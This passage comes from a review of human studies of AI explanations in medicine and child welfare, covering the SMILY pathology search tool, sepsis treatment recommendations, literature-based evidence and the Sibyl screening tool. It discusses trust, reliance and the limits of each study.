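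Each of these medical experiments took place in a single session. A doctor who uses a system for months might learn which kinds of patient it gets wrong, stop reading its explanations, or rely on it too much to notice its mistakes. To find out, a hospital would have to give explanations to only some teams, then compare all the teams' decisions and patient outcomes over several months.

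## Interviews and prototype studies with professionals

Interviews and prototype studies are better than controlled experiments for learning what professionals want from an explanation and how they fit it into their work. Researchers typically watch a dozen or two people use a new tool while thinking aloud, then interview them. With so few participants, and often no agreed right answer, researchers can seldom tell whether the tool improves decisions, but they can discover uses that its designers didn't plan.

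### Searching for similar tissue

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a search tool for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. A pathologist who suspects one grade of prostate cancer often looks for similar images in textbooks or online to check what else the sample could be. SMILY finds similar images from past patients and shows the diagnosis for each. It doesn't recommend a diagnosis, so it resembles Miller's evaluative AI more than a system that gives advice.

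SMILY uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of 128 numbers, then retrieves about 15 past images with the closest numbers. These images may be of little use if, for example, the network has matched a large healthy gland but the pathologist cares about a small abnormal one. In design sessions over several months, three pathologists told Cai and colleagues that they wanted to choose which kind of similarity counted, and that their choice changed as they worked through a case.

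SMILY therefore lets users refine a search by region, example or concept. To refine by region, they crop the image, and the crop becomes the new query. To refine by example, they mark useful results, and SMILY averages the numbers for those images and searches from the average, ignoring the original image. To refine by concept, they move a slider for a medical feature, such as fused glands, which shifts the query:

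$$q' = q + s\,v_c$$

Here $q$ is the list of numbers for the original image, $s$ is the slider's position, and $v_c$ is the direction in which images tend to contain more of the feature. To find these directions, two pathologists labelled the features in 100 images, and a simple classifier learned to separate images with a feature from those without it. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set.

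The sliders changed the results as intended. Pathologists rated how much of the requested feature the results contained, without knowing which results came from a refined search. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it.

### Usefulness, trust and effort

Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images on which other pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY for three images and a conventional search tool for the other three. The conventional tool showed the most similar images in a ranked grid, with no way to refine the search.

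| Average rating, out of 7 | Ranked grid | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Help with thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. They found it less effort to use than the ranked grid, even though it had more controls. In the classifier experiment by Kölmel and colleagues, by contrast, user control made the task more demanding. SMILY probably reduced effort because the ranked grid was laborious. Pathologists paged through the grid looking for relevant images, but with SMILY they usually stayed on the first page and refined the search.

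Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the tools (p = 0.55). But with only 36 diagnoses per tool, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 30 percentage points or more, if each diagnosis was simply right or wrong, so it does not establish whether SMILY makes diagnoses better or worse. The ratings may favour SMILY because its developers ran the study and participants could probably guess which version was new. The grid also lacked other SMILY features, such as grouping results by diagnosis, so refinement may not account for the whole difference.

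### Telling the algorithm's errors from their own

When search results surprised pathologists, they were unsure whether the algorithm or their own judgment was wrong. One kept getting images of a precancerous change and said, "Now I'm questioning myself." To find out, pathologists cropped out whatever they thought had caused the surprising results and searched again. If the surprising images disappear, the cropped feature probably caused them, but if they keep appearing, the pathologist has a reason to reconsider the diagnosis. The test isn't conclusive, because the crop might also remove a real sign of disease, but pathologists can't run it with a fixed list of similar images.

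Pathologists also used refinement to test a diagnosis. How far the glands have fused helps distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer, so some moved the slider back and forth to see where their patient's sample fell between past cases of each grade. Others were reassured when each refinement brought up more images with the diagnosis they suspected.

That reassurance can be circular. Suppose a pathologist suspects grade 4 and marks three grade 4 images as examples. SMILY searches from the average of those images, so it will tend to return more grade 4 images whatever the patient's tissue looks like. Cai and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, and one participant worried about putting too much of his own interpretation into the search. Cai and colleagues suggest that the software could point out refinements the user hasn't tried, or alert the user when a search has found more evidence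 for a different diagnosis.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied 24 intensive-care clinicians who received AI treatment recommendations for sepsis. The model assigned each patient to one of 750 states. It then chose from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, recommending the one with the best estimated effect on survival in that state. The clinicians thought aloud as they treated four patients from hospital records. They had no AI advice for the first patient and a recommendation without an explanation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the five factors that best explained the patient's state. For the fourth, they instead saw a chart comparing five treatments by their estimated value and by how often clinicians had chosen them.

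The SHAP chart raised ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points out of 7 compared with the plain recommendation. But clinicians chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, and 33% of the time when they hadn't seen the recommendation. Each percentage comes from 24 decisions, so it could be off by about 20 points. Agreement was probably low partly because the researchers had picked cases where the model departed from usual practice.

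The clinicians' comments show why a single rate of agreement is hard to interpret:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never let the recommendation affect their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either accepted the whole recommendation or decided alone |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

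One clinician who negotiated planned to give fluids first and add the recommended vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond. Another agreed that the patient needed fluids and was willing to let the AI decide the amount. An experiment that records only acceptance or rejection would count the first clinician as rejecting advice he had mostly accepted.

Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance. That is plausible, since these clinicians weighed several options and could use information that the model lacked. But nobody knew the best treatment for these patients, and following part of a recommendation isn't necessarily safer than following all of it, because the model estimates the value of a combination of doses, which may not apply to one drug without the other.

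The SHAP chart did little to help clinicians choose which part of a recommendation to accept, because it explained how the model had classified the patient, not why it recommended one treatment over another. One clinician wanted to know why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would lead to fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart didn't answer this contrastive question, so the clinician rejected the recommendation. The chart of alternatives made comparison easier, but clinicians rated cases with it 1.08 points harder on a 7-point scale than cases without AI.

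Eleven clinicians said they would examine the patient next, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The model had no access to such tests. On a real ward, disagreement with the AI could therefore be useful even if the explanation is poor, because it prompts a doctor to gather information that may settle the question.

### Published research as a reason to accept advice

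Yang and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians for *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, according to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague*. When doctors disagree about a treatment, they look up published studies and consider how good each one is and how closely it fits the patient. Yang and colleagues built a prototype based on this practice. It uses the language model GPT-3 to find and summarise such studies, then shows them beside the AI's suggestion. Doctors preferred this evidence to an explanation of how the AI works.

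Doctors know how to read a clinical trial, but few have learned to read a SHAP chart. Searching the literature also takes some skill. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), which describes another literature-based tool, mentions training that teaches clinicians to turn a question into search terms by naming the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. A tool that runs the search could spare them that work. Yang told Healio in its *Q&A* (2023) that this would be especially useful in hospitals without librarians.

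The interviews don't show whether doctors would reject more wrong suggestions with the prototype. A trial can show that a drug works for most patients with heart failure, but not that the AI correctly diagnosed heart failure in a particular patient. If the software searched only for research that supports its suggestion, it could also make nearly any suggestion look well founded. In the fact-checking experiments, the retrieved evidence that helped people resist wrong answers could contradict the AI as well as support it.

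### What child-welfare screeners asked for and used

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. When someone reports possible child abuse, a team of them decides whether the agency should investigate. A model trained on 461 factors gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Teams tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their own view, and one team wished it knew where the score came from.

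In interviews, screeners wanted to know how much each factor mattered and were interested in what might change a child's risk. Some also wanted to see similar past cases, though others thought these would take too long to read. Zytek and colleagues designed a display for each request, including a list of factors with SHAP values and a "sandbox" in which screeners could change up to four factors and see the new score.

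The screeners objected to the similar cases once they saw the design. Their training discourages them from judging one family by another that looks alike, since this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling predictions. The researchers left that display out of the final test, in which 13 screeners made 73 case assessments and named the displays that had helped:

| Display | Share of assessments in which screeners called it helpful |
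|---|---|
| Factors for this case | 91.8% |
| Typical factor values for past cases with a given score | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% |
| Importance of factors across all cases | 0% |

Screeners had been interested in what-if questions, but they found the sandbox helpful in only 12 of the 73 assessments. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the sandbox helps only people with a specific question in mind, and that screeners had little time for a second display. Teams in the county spend five to ten minutes on a case, mostly going over the details. A typical run of refinements by example in SMILY took 139 seconds, which would be roughly a quarter to a half of the time for a case.

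The sandbox also let screeners get a score for a child with contradictory ages, because the model recorded age both as a number and as a set of age groups, and screeners could change one without the other. Screeners worried that colleagues would take the sandbox's results as advice about what to change in a family's life, although the model hadn't learned cause and effect. They thought the sandbox would suit supervisors reviewing past decisions.

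Even the popular list of factors had to be revised, because it showed every factor and screeners wanted only those that mattered. The new version shows ten by default, so most users get a short fixed explanation and others can ask for more.

The 91.8% figure measures opinion. Zytek and colleagues used real descriptions of abuse reports but artificial data for the factors, so they couldn't check decisions against what happened to the children. When screeners explained why they trusted the model, the most common reason was that its score matched their intuition. If they trust the score mainly when they already agree with it, it will seldom help them notice a case they have misjudged.

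### Preferences and behaviour

Professionals nearly always say they want explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular staff, all of whom thought explanations made an AI tool more valuable. But people who like explanations may still not act on the AI's advice. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* describes 16 cancer doctors and pharmacists who tried five types of explanation. They generally liked the explanations but remained sceptical of the AI.

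Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians tested an interactive tool. It made them significantly more confident (p = 0.018) but not significantly more accurate. They came to trust it by checking that the factors it ranked highest matched what they knew about the disease. This check would miss the kind of misleading explanation that Kayser and colleagues tested. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, concludes that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

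Designers still have to rely heavily on opinions. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers that proposed interfaces for health professionals. Clinical diagnosis was the subject of 29 papers, diagnosis from tissue of 8, treatment planning of 8 and screening for disease of 4, with a few papers covering more than one. The review derives 12 design patterns from these papers, such as showing a patient's data beside those of a comparable group, and includes advice on when to use each.

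Sheng and colleagues noticed that the reasons given for some patterns came mainly from the designers, so they asked 12 health professionals for their views. They then had 14 interface designers try the patterns in their own sketches, and these designers found the patterns helpful. So the patterns are a good record of which formats designers and clinicians consider suitable for a task, but this testing doesn't show which formats lead to better decisions.

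### Time pressure and daily work

Professionals want more explanation in some cases than in others. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse says that a suggestion to move a patient to another bed needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which staff could confuse with chronic lung disease. Another nurse says that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, wanted to know why the AI had classed a patient as high risk, but most often looked for explanations only in certain cases.

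Yang told Healio that using published studies as explanations suits settings where decisions are less urgent. Emergency doctors wanted the AI to condense all the evidence into a short summary, but a summary could leave out the detail that shows a study doesn't apply to the patient. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research by Wysocki and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced staff and clarified ambiguous cases, but took extra effort and could reinforce a mistaken first impression.

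Hospitals that use AI tools daily have had mixed experiences. Sivaraman and colleagues cite two studies in which the extra work frustrated clinicians. They also describe two early-warning systems for sepsis, Sepsis Watch and TREWS, that staff came to accept after initial doubts. These systems mostly help staff decide which patients to see first, and anyone who distrusts a warning can easily ignore it. Acceptance doesn't mean that patients benefit, and Sivaraman and colleagues add that early-warning systems for sepsis have generally not changed treatment or outcomes.

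Like the medical experiments, the studies of SMILY, the sepsis recommendations and Sibyl took place in sessions arranged by the researchers, so they can't show how often staff would open an explanation in daily work. A hospital could find out by logging when staff open each display, how long they spend on it, and whether they then change their decision. A tool that staff rarely used could still be worth having, for example if pathologists refined a search for only one sample in twenty but would otherwise have misdiagnosed those samples.
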